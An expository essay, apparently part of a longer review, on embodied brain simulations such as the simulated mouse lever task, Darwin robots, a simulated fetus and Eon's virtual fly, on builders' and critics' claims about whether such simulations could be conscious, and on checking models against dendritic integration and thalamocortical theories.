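4. The program reads the new muscle lengths and converts them into firing rates, which drive layer 4 cells in touch cortex.
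5. Signals from touch cortex pass through the basal ganglia and thalamus back to the layer 5 cells of motor cortex.

The modeler has to choose how to convert firing rates into muscle activation and muscle lengths into firing rates. Even a simple average involves a compromise. If N cells fire independently and at random, r times a second each, an average over a time T has a typical error of

$$\text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,r\,T}}$$

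With 100 cells firing 10 times a second, averaging over 100 milliseconds gives an error of about 10%, and averaging over 20 milliseconds gives about 22%. The longer average makes the muscle command steadier but more out of date.

The mouse pushed and pulled as intended, and the cells in touch cortex followed the movement. But the rhythm came from a separate group of model neurons that switched between "push" and "pull" once a second and received no signals from the limb. The basal ganglia cells, which lie on the return path, fired almost uniformly throughout. The mouse would therefore probably have kept moving without signals from its muscles. Feedback had a clearer effect when Kuniyoshi and colleagues switched on learning in a model cerebellum. The cerebellum received the difference between the actual strength of the movement and a target they had set, and after ten seconds the lever moved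 about 2.3 times as far.

### Keeping brain and body in step

The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. If it controlled a physical robot at that speed, a correction needed within 20 milliseconds would take 640 milliseconds to arrive. A dropped object falls 2 millimeters in 20 milliseconds but 2 meters in 640 milliseconds, because the distance grows with the square of the time. A robot that began to tip over would hit the floor before the simulated cortex responded.

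One solution is to simulate the body too and pause it when necessary. In the lever experiment, each part of the simulation computed 100 milliseconds of model time and then paused until the others had caught up. Slow computers therefore add no delay in model time. But pausing doesn't change how often the simulated brain receives information about the limb, which is still only every 100 milliseconds of model time.

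Waiting also slows learning. At 32 times slower than real time, 1,000 seconds of experience take about nine hours, and a year takes 32 years. At the speed that Bossard and colleagues report for the larger Blue Brain cortex, the same 1,000 seconds would take ten days.

The other solution is to simplify the brain model until it can keep up with a real robot.

### The Neurosciences Institute's robots

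Gerald Edelman's Neurosciences Institute built a series of robots called Darwin, which it described as brain-based devices. According to *Neurorobotics*, a history of the field, they fit a definition that Anil Seth, Olaf Sporns and Jeffrey Krichmar gave in 2004. The device must perform a task in a structured environment and be controlled by a simulated nervous system that reflects the brain's architecture and dynamics at some level.

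The robot Darwin X had a camera, whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder, and its model hippocampus contained place cells, which fired at particular locations. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* reports that the robot's behavior and place cell activity stayed stable when researchers disabled one or more of its senses. Because the researchers could track every model neuron, they also found that very different patterns of activity could make the same place cell fire on different trials. The neural activity behind a robot's navigation may therefore vary from trial to trial even when the robot always finds its way.

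*Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience* describes a mental rotation task performed by Darwin XIII, a humanoid robot 50 centimeters tall. The robot saw an object for a second, waited a second, and then saw either the same object, possibly rotated, or a different one. If the objects matched, it had up to two seconds to respond with its left arm. Its spiking network ran on a desktop computer, and a small PC on its back relayed the signals. The task's long stages left room for some delay, but the million-neuron thalamocortical model that Edelman built with Eugene Izhikevich would still have been far too slow, because it needed a minute to compute each simulated second.

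### The simulated fetus

In *An Embodied Brain Model of the Human Foetus*, Yamada, Kanazawa and colleagues (2016) gave a much larger cortex a much more detailed body. The cortex has 2.6 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 5.3 billion synapses, with long-range wiring based on brain scans of 15 preterm infants. The body is modelled on a foetus at 32 weeks of gestation and has 390 muscles and 3,000 touch receptors. It floats in simulated fluid inside an elastic womb.

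Random input to the motor neurons started the fetus moving, and feedback from its muscles then kept it moving without further input. Yamada and colleagues simulated 1,000 seconds of movement in the womb while the cortical synapses changed through spike-timing-dependent plasticity. They then repeated the simulation with the same body and brain on a hard, flat bed.

The cortex that had learned in the womb had more regions that responded to a single body part than the one that had learned on the bed. Of the regions that responded to muscle and joint signals, 21% needed input from several body parts at once, compared with 32% after learning on the bed. This is partly because fluid and membrane press on a whole limb together, so touch signals from the same body part rise and fall together. On a bed, a kicking leg changes the forces on the rest of the body, which mixes up signals from different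 parts. Yamada and colleagues then put both cortices into a newborn's body with working vision. The womb-trained cortex had more regions that responded only when sight and bodily sensation came together.

This is good evidence that, in the model, the body and its surroundings shape what the cortex learns. But the spinal circuit produces the movements, and Yamada and colleagues describe no path from the cortex to the muscles. If there is none, the cortex never affects the body's movements, and deleting it would leave every kick unchanged. This may be realistic for a fetus, whose early movements come largely from the spinal cord. The model also has no thalamus, and its cortex has no layers.

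### A million neurons and one forelimb

The Human Brain Project, a large European research program, built the Neurorobotics Platform to connect brain models to simulated bodies. In *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks*, Feldotto, Eppler and colleagues (2022) tested it with a model of 1,005,905 neurons and about 1.59 billion synapses, connected to a simulated mouse forelimb holding a joystick. More than 80% of the neurons were in the cerebellum, and only about 153,000 were in the cortex.

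The simulation ran about 145 times slower than real time on one process, 21 times slower on 32, and slightly slower on 64 than on 32. Half a second into each run, a script fed strong random input to one group of layer 1 cells in motor cortex. The program took the muscle command from the same group, and the limb pushed the joystick, so the movement hardly depended on the other million or so neurons. Feldotto and colleagues call the connection "naive" and were testing the software, so the result is not evidence that the model can control a limb as a mouse does.

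The lever experiment of 2023 used the same cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, and added the missing signals from the muscles. The brain model has a thalamocortical loop, and one of its two thalamic nuclei is called the ventromedial nucleus. In mice, matrix cells in that nucleus woke sleeping animals, but the model's version projects to layer 4 of touch cortex, as a relay nucleus would. The model treats every neuron as a point, so the layer 5 cells that move the lever have no apical tufts.

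Two rodent projects from 2026 don't fill this gap. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a realistic rat body that walks under the control of a model spinal circuit. In *Mus siliconus*, Oota, Yokota and Mori (2026) propose a whole mouse with muscles, tendons and touch, but plan to represent its neurons as simple oscillators.

### The worm, the fly and the sphinx

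Researchers have mapped the wiring of the whole brain in the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. BAAIWorm connects a detailed model of some of the worm's circuits to a simulated body in a closed loop. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that this model adds little to the wiring map, since every neuron has the same settings and the strength of each connection is its number of synapses times one constant. Without any training on behavior, the model could still predict much of the path from tasting sugar to feeding, and from a touch on the antennae to grooming.

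In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of this brain model in a virtual body. The fly walks toward food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes several shortcuts. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which may be too slow for some behaviors. The team set the strength of each signal's effect by hand. Only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain, affect the body. Visual signals reach the brain model but barely influence the fly's behavior, and controllers already trained to imitate real flies produce the walking movements.

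In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of them. In The Transmitter article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly.

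In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and two colleagues (2026) showed that the worry is reasonable. They connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. An artificial network, trained by reward, converted the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, but they called the result "biologically meaningless". The journal's reviewers judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

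Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, largely agreed with the critics, telling The Transmitter that the fly isn't a full copy and that "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon also says that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough. The walking reveals almost nothing about the fly's wiring. The feeding and grooming responses are better evidence, but Shiu's model had already produced those without a body. A useful control would be to scramble the wiring and see which behaviors remain.

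A newer map of a male fly includes the nerve cord, so modelers could replace the trained controllers with the fly's own circuits. Mineault finds that most popular demonstrations with public code don't yet complete the loop from sensation to movement. In one, a fly appears to play the video game Beat Saber, but the program had learned only one track and made little use of what the fly saw.

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, within two years. Learning may be a harder problem than size. Fly brains vary little between individuals, and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what mammalian cortex does depends on learning. Synapse counts may therefore predict much less about a mouse than about a fly.

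### Whether consciousness needs a body

One argument for a body is that activity in the cortex gets its meaning from the body's interactions with the world. A spike in touch cortex indicates something about an arm because the arm's contact with objects causes such spikes and moving the arm changes them, so the same spike would indicate nothing in a cortex that has never had an arm. The sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë goes further and holds that to perceive is to use practical knowledge of how sensations change as one moves.

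In *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* (2019), Yasuo Kuniyoshi suggests how a sense of self might begin this way. (He worked on the fetus model and is not the Kuniyoshi of the lever experiment.) A fetus that touches itself feels the contact in two places at once, which distinguishes its body from the wall of the womb. After birth, the infant has no motor command that could predict another person's touch, and the surprise may teach it to tell itself from others. This is a hypothesis about cognition and self-awareness, though, and an animal might feel pain without making either distinction.

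Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth emphasize the body's internal state more. On their views, consciousness arises from the brain sensing and regulating a living body, including its heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. A virtual forelimb would do little to meet this requirement, because it has no internal state that must be regulated to keep it alive.

The standard reply is that people can be conscious while their bodies do almost nothing. During REM sleep, the brainstem paralyzes most muscles and the outside world has little influence, yet people dream vividly, often of moving about. People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware although they can usually move only their eyes.

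These cases are strong evidence against the claim that consciousness requires moving the body at the same time. But they don't refute Damasio or Seth, because dreamers and paralyzed people still have hearts and lungs that send signals to the brain. These people also have years of bodily experience. Perhaps a cortex needs that experience first, even if it can later do without a body.

A simulation could have that past. Yamada and colleagues froze the synapses of their simulated cortex after it had learned, and they could have kept running it with no body attached. It's also hard to see why a past in a body should matter in itself. If two cortices had identical synapses and identical activity, but only one had ever had a body, either both should be conscious or neither should. Experience in a body would then matter only as a way of getting the right wiring, and copying the wiring from an animal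 would work just as well.

The sensorimotor theory makes an active body, or at least the skills of using one, a condition for perception. Damasio's and Seth's views require a body for the system to regulate, and biological naturalism requires living material, which a virtual body can't provide. The other main theories don't list a body among their conditions. Workspace theory requires systems that can use information for memory, speech and action, but not necessarily limbs. In integrated information theory, a body outside the conscious system matters only through its effects on that system's own causal structure. Dendritic integration theory requires coupled tufts and somas and a loop through the non-specific thalamus. By that standard, attaching a virtual mouse to the whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku would bring it no closer to consciousness, because the simulation would still have passive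 dendrites and no thalamus.

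## What builders and critics have said about consciousness in these simulations

People who build brain simulations have made four different claims about consciousness, and press reports often run them together:

- The simulation will help researchers study consciousness.
- It will behave as a conscious animal or person does.
- It will be conscious.
- It might be conscious, so people should be careful how they treat it.

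Someone can accept the claim that these simulations help researchers study consciousness and still reject the other three. For example, a researcher can learn about anesthesia from a model without thinking that the model was ever awake. Builders have generally made this modest claim in their papers and the bolder ones only in interviews.

### Edelman's conscious artifact

Izhikevich and Edelman mention consciousness only twice in their 2008 paper. They explain that they started with the thalamus and cortex because these are "necessary for human consciousness", and they end by hoping to test hypotheses about how perception and consciousness arise. Structures can be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient, and the paper doesn't suggest that the model is or will be conscious. In a grant summary posted on Grantome, their institute similarly argues that nobody understands how the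 activity of millions of neurons leads to consciousness, and that large detailed models would be a useful way to explore the brain's basic principles.

Edelman wanted to go further and build a conscious artifact. Krichmar (2021), in *Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, recalls a 2006 meeting at which Edelman described a roadmap for doing so, which was apparently never published. In a January 2009 interview with Discover magazine, *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009), Edelman said that scientists would someday succeed. Asked when the first conscious artifact would emerge from his laboratory, he replied that the million-neuron model already had "some lovely properties that are necessary to the idea", meaning its self-sustained activity, cortex-like rhythms and resting state.

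Again, "necessary" is defensible, but nobody has suggested that Destexhe's self-sustaining network of 20 neurons was on the way to consciousness.

Edelman also proposed a test in which the artifact would report back in some kind of language while scientists kept changing the test without telling it what they were looking for. If it coped with every change, they could be fairly sure it was conscious. The 2008 model couldn't take this test because it had no senses and no way to report anything. A pass would directly show only that the artifact behaved as if it were conscious. Whether to conclude that it was conscious would depend on how far such behavior counts as evidence of experience in a machine.

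### Markram, from 2006 to 2026

In May 2006, a year into the Blue Brain Project, Henry Markram told an audience in Boston that the work "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to Boston University's *Mind over Matter*.

Two years later, Markram was far more confident. Lehrer (2008) reports in *Out of the Blue* that Markram expected to simulate a complete rat brain within two years and a human brain within ten. "If we build this brain right, it will do everything," he said. Asked whether that included self-consciousness, he answered, "When I say everything, I mean everything." At the time, the project had simulated one column of about 10,000 neurons.

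Markram called consciousness a massive exchange of information among brain cells, and said he didn't see why a precise enough model of that information wouldn't generate a conscious mind. His argument depends on its premise, a form of computational functionalism, which integrated information theory rejects.

In 2009, the year he attacked IBM's cat-scale announcement, Markram promised a TED audience a digital human brain within ten years. *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010) quotes him describing gamma oscillations that had appeared in the simulated column without anyone building them in. One famous theory holds that such oscillations are the basis of consciousness. "I don't think that Blue Brain is conscious at this point, though," Markram added. He compared the emergence of consciousness to a liquid turning into a gas, and hoped the project might find out how much detail a machine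 needs before consciousness emerges.

The comparison overlooks that anyone can see when water boils, but there is no agreed way to tell when a simulated column has become conscious. Adding detail step by step wouldn't show at what point the column became conscious, or whether it did.

By 2011 Markram was lowering expectations. He told the journal *Science* that Blue Brain was building a facility for making brain models, and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped (quoted by the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac in *How Blue is the Sky?*, 2021).

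The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, which dates from 2022 or later, says that simulating consciousness was never a goal and that the media often focused on it. But Markram, the project's founder, had himself told journalists that the machine might become conscious. The denial may still be literally true, since a founder can expect a result without making it a goal.

The FAQ's answer is much more cautious. It says nobody knows what consciousness requires. If it depends on every atomic interaction in the brain, simulating it is probably decades or centuries away. If the basic interactions between neurons are enough, something that looks like consciousness could appear sooner. The FAQ adds that "simulating consciousness is not the same as consciousness itself". This is hard to reconcile with Markram's position in 2008 that a sufficiently precise model would produce real consciousness.

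Markram's recent claims are about intelligence. In a January 2026 interview with The Innovator, he said that INAIT, a company he co-founded, had worked out how the brain learns cause and effect. He thinks current AI only observes the world, while a brain takes part in it. INAIT had raised an initial $65 million. Its first product makes forecasts for businesses, and later ones are supposed to control robots. Markram said that when the system is plugged into a humanoid robot, it "understands I am a robot".

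That comes close to claiming self-awareness, but Markram never mentions consciousness in the interview. "Understands" could mean only that the system works out what kind of body it has and acts accordingly. Customers could check this by giving the robot an unfamiliar job. Markram offered no test results. A good result would support his claim about causal learning but wouldn't show whether the robot experienced anything.

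### A tool for studying consciousness

The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the 2025 announcement of the whole-cortex model, lists understanding consciousness as a possible use, alongside research on Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. The two scientists it quotes, Anton Arkhipov and Tadashi Yamazaki, talk about scale, precision and biological detail but don't mention consciousness. The announcement is much more modest than Markram's interviews of 2008 and 2010, even though the model is hundreds of times larger than the column he described.

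The Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found, also studied consciousness. Its final phase included research on how networks of neurons relate to consciousness and its disorders.

Even this kind of claim needs some support, because a model can help to study an explanation only if it contains the parts that the explanation involves. The whole-cortex model, which has no thalamus, could help to study how activity spreads between cortical areas, but not what the thalamus contributes.

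### The revolt against the Human Brain Project

Markram and other European researchers proposed the Human Brain Project in 2010, with a simulation of the human brain as its centerpiece. The European Commission selected the project in 2013, and direct funding totaled almost half a billion euros over ten years, according to the Blue Brain Project.

In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the Commission, complaining that the project was too narrow and badly run and threatening to boycott it. A plan to drop cognitive neuroscience from the core of the project had escalated the dispute. Wolfgang Marquardt then led a mediation on the project's scientific plan and management. In 2016 the project shifted its focus from simulating a human brain to building shared tools for neuroscience.

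The Blue Brain Project maintains that the simulation effort met all its scientific milestones in the two years it led the project, and that money earmarked for simulation then went to other groups. Frégnac, who had criticized the project in Nature in 2014, thinks the trouble started earlier, when Markram and his partners recast a plan to understand the brain as a plan for new computing technology. Many neuroscientists felt that this change removed the part they cared about.

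The letter was about science policy, not whether a simulation could be conscious, but the dispute over cognitive neuroscience matters for that question too. Cognitive experiments are the ones in which people report what they see or fail to see. Without them, the builders of a simulated human brain would have little data on awareness to compare it with.

### Frégnac's critique

Frégnac borrows the term "neuromyth" from the scholar Jur Koksma to describe the story that building a digital brain will reveal the physical nature of the mind. He objects that the promise itself became the justification for the funding, with a ten-year deadline that made it seem urgent and achievable. He doesn't simply mean that the story is false.

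Frégnac's scientific objection is that sparse firing and traveling waves appear in large models whatever their level of biological detail, so their appearance in Blue Brain's circuit doesn't show that the detail was right. He says that treating such activity as equivalent to that of a conscious brain would be "one bridge too far". He doesn't identify anyone who made that claim, and Markram had said the opposite in 2010. But visitors understandably got that impression. Blue Brain showed Lehrer a film of the glowing column set to "The Blue Danube", and he wrote of "watching the supercomputer think".

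Frégnac also discusses an "imitation game" that Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute proposed in 2015. An expert tries to tell recordings of real tissue from recordings of simulated tissue. Frégnac warns that a simulation could pass even with the wrong mixture of excitation and inhibition.

Silence can be misleading too. Suppose two cells rest at −70 mV and each has a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens. The second also has an open inhibitory conductance of 20 nanosiemens that pulls its voltage toward −70 mV, where it already is. Both cells are silent, at the same voltage. Now inject 0.15 nanoamperes into each:

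$$\Delta V_1 = \frac{0.15\text{ nA}}{10\text{ nS}} = 15\text{ mV}, \qquad \Delta V_2 = \frac{0.15\text{ nA}}{30\text{ nS}} = 5\text{ mV}$$

The second cell responds a third as strongly, which an expert who saw only the silent recordings could not have known.

These points reflect a more general complaint that the projects collected data without a theory. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, design their machines to test predictions, and theorists help from the start. The Moon program had a clear criterion of success, which was getting the astronauts home. Frégnac sees no such criterion for a simulated brain. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, had made a similar objection when Blue Brain began, calling it "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model.

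I think this is the critics' best point where consciousness is concerned.

Without a theory of what consciousness requires, no result from a simulation could be evidence for or against the simulation being conscious. Frégnac acknowledges that some leading researchers, including Stanislas Dehaene, expect machines to become conscious one day. But their arguments rest on brain imaging and simplified models of cortex and thalamus. If they are right, consciousness doesn't require the level of detail in Blue Brain's simulations.

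### The builders' replies

In Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part One*, Markram answered both experimenters and theorists. Experimenters say that too little is known to build a brain. He replied that nobody knows how much is enough, and that a model can fill gaps in knowledge. For example, the 55 types of neuron in Blue Brain's column allow 3,025 types of connection. Researchers had mapped around 20 of these in 40 years, and Blue Brain predicted the rest.

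Theorists object that a model with so many parameters can be made to fit anything. Markram replies that measurements confine each parameter to a range and that the parameters constrain one another. He is partly right, but the constraints can be loose. The Hay cell, for example, had hundreds of acceptable versions.

Markram also conceded that simulations can't prove anything definitively and that experiments must test their predictions. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), who include a member of Blue Brain, are similarly measured in their defense of simulation. They argue that it will probably be indispensable for connecting single neurons to whole brain systems, and they want simulators at several levels of detail. Their argument does not depend on any claim that a simulation could be conscious.

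Markram suggested to Lehrer that even failure would be informative. If a complete simulated brain turned out not to be conscious, he said, the question would be "What are we missing?" Such a result would be a major discovery, but only if someone could establish that the simulation wasn't conscious. If it merely failed to talk or behave sensibly, the cause might be a modelling error such as a badly set synapse.

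### Who has claimed what

A dash in the table means that the statement doesn't make the claim.

| Statement | Helps study consciousness | Will behave as if conscious | Will be conscious | Calls for moral caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich and Edelman, paper, 2008 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Markram, interviews, 2008 and 2010 | Yes | Yes | Probably, with enough detail | – |
| Edelman, interview, 2009 | Implied | Yes, a future artifact | Yes, a future artifact | Yes, as a personal view |
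| Blue Brain FAQ, 2022 or later | Yes | Possibly | Unknown | – |
| Allen Institute, announcement, 2025 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Markram, interview, 2026 | – | Lifelike robots | – | – |

The Allen Institute's announcement and the 2008 paper claim only that simulations can help researchers study consciousness. Ordinary scientific evidence can support this claim, such as a model that explains why a magnetic pulse spreads through the cortex during waking but dies out during sleep. Some smaller thalamocortical models have already produced results like this.

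Only a simulation with a body or some other way to respond can provide behavioral evidence, and no large cortical model yet does anything that would make an observer suspect it is conscious. Neither good behavior nor a match with recordings is enough to show that a simulation is conscious without a theory to interpret it. Koch and Giulio Tononi, for example, deny that a digital simulation would be conscious however well it behaved.

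### Moral caution

Even a small chance of causing suffering can be a reason for caution. Edelman said that he would feel bad about unplugging a conscious artifact, even though it wouldn't be alive. He also considered the objection that making one might add to the suffering in the world, and answered that its body and brain would be quite different from ours. That is a weak answer, because an animal can suffer even if its brain is quite different from ours.

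The question of consciousness is awkward for builders because they often recommend simulation as a way to avoid the ethical problems of animal research. Izhikevich and Edelman say simulation allows experiments that would be physically or ethically impossible in animals. The Allen Institute suggests simulating epilepsy and trying out treatments "safely in a digital environment". Markram proposed altering the model to see what disease results. These experiments are harmless if the simulation feels nothing, but a builder who expects a detailed enough simulation to be conscious can't also assume that giving it seizures is harmless.

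When Kushner raised the charge of playing God, Markram said that understanding the brain might reduce human conflict and that "We're just trying to build a little model," but neither of them mentioned the model's welfare.

For now, builders can reasonably say that the chance of suffering is very small and that the runs are short. An hour of computing on Fugaku produces less than two minutes of cortical activity. Faster machines or many copies running at once would weaken the second point. A careful builder could keep simulations of seizures brief and use simpler models when those are enough to answer the same question. Builders could also save the final state of a run so that the simulation could be restarted later. This might ease Edelman's worry about unplugging it, but it wouldn't reduce any suffering during the run.

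## Checking the simulations against dendritic and thalamocortical theories

Dendritic integration theory is unusually easy to check against a simulation, because it depends on one type of cell, one mechanism inside that cell and one loop through the thalamus. The older thalamocortical theories are vaguer, but they also require connections and kinds of activity that a simulation either has or lacks.

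### What dendritic integration theory claims

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum introduced the theory in 2020. In the theory, feedback to the tuft of a layer 5 cell supplies context, such as expectations, for the sensory signals that reach the cell's base. During conscious states the two ends of the cell are coupled, so context can change the cell's output. Consciousness would stop if enough of these cells decoupled.

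The non-specific thalamus controls the coupling through metabotropic receptors, which act by slow chemical reactions inside the cell. The layer 5 cells also drive the non-specific thalamus, which projects back to their apical dendrites. On this theory, a person is conscious of whatever the cells taking part in this loop represent at that moment. Other cortical processing can still guide behavior, but unconsciously. Larkum adds, in the abstract of a talk, *Dendritic Integration Theory - Why anesthesia blocks consciousness*, that this cellular mechanism allows complex activity to sustain itself across the thalamocortical system.

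The theory can explain visual masking because the loop takes time. In masking, people may never see an image if a second one appears in the same place 50 to 70 milliseconds later. The first image starts the loop, but by the time its signal returns to the tufts, the signal from the second image has reached the cortex and takes over the loop.

The theory leaves open how many cells have to be coupled, and whether the thalamus couples the whole cortex at once or can select small patches of it.

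### Anesthesia and the apical dendrites

Signals from the senses still reach the cortex of an anesthetized animal and make its cells fire, so it is unclear what anesthesia disrupts. Suzuki and Larkum's 2020 experiment on mice suggested an answer. As Suzuki and Aru describe it, the experimenters made the apical dendrites sensitive to light and built a tiny optical probe that lit only their far ends, to imitate feedback from other parts of the brain. They measured how far the signal traveled with electrodes placed along the dendrites.

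In awake mice, the signal quickly reached the cell bodies and made them fire. Under anesthesia with isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, it faded on the way. Blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors or one class of acetylcholine receptor weakened the coupling in awake mice, and so did silencing the posterior medial nucleus of the thalamus.

An earlier experiment that Masanori Murayama and Larkum published in 2009 gives some idea of the size of the effect. They blew a puff of air at a hind limb and measured calcium signals in the apical dendrites. Compared with those under anesthesia, the signals were four times as strong in quiet, awake animals and 14 times as strong when the animal moved the limb in response. The larger figure may partly reflect the movement itself rather than perception alone.

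In *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) reported that different anesthetics made layer 5 pyramidal cells in mice, but no other cortical cell type, fire in step. According to Suzuki and Aru, this change coincided with the loss and recovery of consciousness, and the apical dendrites fell out of step with their cell bodies. During sleep spindles, too, the dendrites follow the rhythm but the cell bodies don't.

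These results are good evidence that anesthesia disrupts the coupling, but there are several reasons to doubt that the coupling is what consciousness depends on:

- Anesthetics do many things at once. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*, for instance, traces one drug's effect on these cells to a potassium channel.
- People given ketamine often report vivid dreams afterward. If ketamine alone decouples the cells, then decoupling and experience can occur together. The mice also received xylazine, a sedative, so the experiment can't settle this.
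- Silencing the posterior medial nucleus decoupled cells in mice that were awake. A defender can answer that consciousness stops only when enough cells decouple, but without a number that reply is hard to test.
- Beaulieu-Laroche and Toloza (2019), in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, found that calcium signals in the dendrites and cell bodies of mouse layer 5 cells were highly correlated, and that neither visual stimuli nor running changed this. That fits the idea that waking cells are coupled. But if the two ends nearly always act together, it's harder to see how coupling could select what an animal is conscious of.

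### From theories to a checklist

The thalamocortical theories overlap with this one but ask for different things:

- In 1998, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that neurons contribute to experience only while they belong to a large cluster, spread over the thalamus and cortex, whose members affect one another much more than they affect other neurons. Two-way connections have to hold the cluster together for hundreds of milliseconds, and it must be able to enter a very large number of different states.
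- Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues, also in 1998, required two kinds of loop to be active together, at around 40 cycles a second. Loops through specific nuclei supply the content of experience, and loops through non-specific nuclei supply its context.
- Talis Bachmann, who later worked on dendritic integration theory, had argued since the 1980s that cells representing something in the cortex make it conscious only if the non-specific thalamus also acts on them.

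Taken together, these theories suggest six things to look for in a simulation:

1. BAC firing, as shown by the paired test of tuft and soma.
2. A specific loop, in which the cortex drives relay cells that drive it back.
3. A non-specific thalamus that projects widely, reaches the tufts and receives signals from the cortex.
4. Arousal control, or some way to move the model between waking and sleep or anesthesia.
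5. Long-range connections between different cortical areas.
6. Lasting activity, which continues for a few hundred milliseconds after a stimulus or without any outside input.

No single theory requires all six. The list includes arousal control, for example, because consciousness comes and goes while the brain's wiring stays the same.

### How the main models score

In the table, "setting" means that the modeler can change the model's state but nothing in the program does. "Partly" under lasting activity usually means that the program has to keep supplying current or random input.

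| Model | BAC firing | Specific loop | Non-specific thalamus | Arousal control | Long-range cortex | Lasting activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traub and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Hill and Tononi | No | Yes | No | Setting | Partly | Partly |
| Dehaene and Changeux | No | Yes | No | Setting | Yes | Yes |
| Izhikevich and Edelman | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
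| Markram and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Billeh and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Müller and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Setting | Yes | Partly |
| Whyte and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kuriyama and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Isbister and colleagues | Untested | No | Input only | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Several of these scores are debatable. Izhikevich and Edelman's model gets "partly" for BAC firing because its dendrites fire spikes but were never given the paired test. It also gets "partly" for the non-specific thalamus because the axons there are modeled on those of a relay nucleus. Traub's network has the connections to form a loop, but in one test no signal travelled all the way around it.

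The Blue Brain models get "partly" for arousal because their calcium level is only a partial substitute for a neuromodulator. For the larger of them, even a successful test for BAC firing wouldn't settle much, because the substitute for missing cortical input goes to the soma. A cell could be capable of BAC firing but have little input to trigger it. Hill and Tononi's model gets "partly" for lasting activity because its clearest self-sustained rhythm occurs in its sleep setting, which is the wrong state for these theories.

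The "yes" for BAC firing in the Whyte model is the most contestable score. In that model, a calcium spike switches the soma to bursting. The model has BAC firing if the term means that two inputs interact in a certain way, but no program has it, not even the most detailed Hay cell, if the term means that calcium flows through channels in a dendrite.

The models with the most detailed neurons mostly have no thalamocortical loop. The whole-cortex simulation on Fugaku, the Allen Institute's V1 and both Blue Brain cortices contain thousands or millions of branching cells, but none of their cortical cells sends a spike to a thalamic one. Among the models with working loops, Hill and Tononi's and Dehaene and Changeux's represent each neuron with a single voltage, and the Müller model has no individual neurons. Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 model came closest to combining dendrites and loops at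 a large scale, though the much smaller Whyte model combines them more convincingly.

### The functional reading

Suppose a future model earned a "yes" in every column. Whether that would make it conscious depends on why the theories mention these parts.

On a functional reading, tufts and loops matter because they combine sensory signals with context, select which combinations get through, and spread the result. Any system whose parts play the same roles would therefore be conscious, including a faithful simulation. Many functionalists would add that the parts must play those roles for other inputs too, not just the ones in a single run.

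Deciding what counts as a faithful simulation is hard. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) cites an argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that complex, integrated functions tightly constrain the structure that performs them, even at fine scales. For example, a layer 5 cell's role may include how it responds to acetylcholine. A functionalist could then accept that a simulated brain could be conscious in principle and still reject every model in the table as not faithful enough.

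### The biological reading

On a biological reading, the same loops made of the wrong material would not produce experience. The philosopher Ned Block says the dispute is over whether the computational role or the material that fills it determines consciousness. A keynote abstract from ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, objects that the two can't be separated in living, conscious beings. If so, nobody could copy the role into a computer while leaving out only the material. But the abstract concedes that the neuroscience isn't settled.

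Some of the researchers who developed dendritic integration theory lean toward a biological view of consciousness without quite adopting it. In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) discuss large language models, and two of their three arguments are much weaker when applied to a simulated cortex. These are that language models receive only an impoverished, coded input and that they lack anything like a thalamocortical system. A cortical simulation can take in films or signals from a virtual body, and some simulations include thalamocortical loops.

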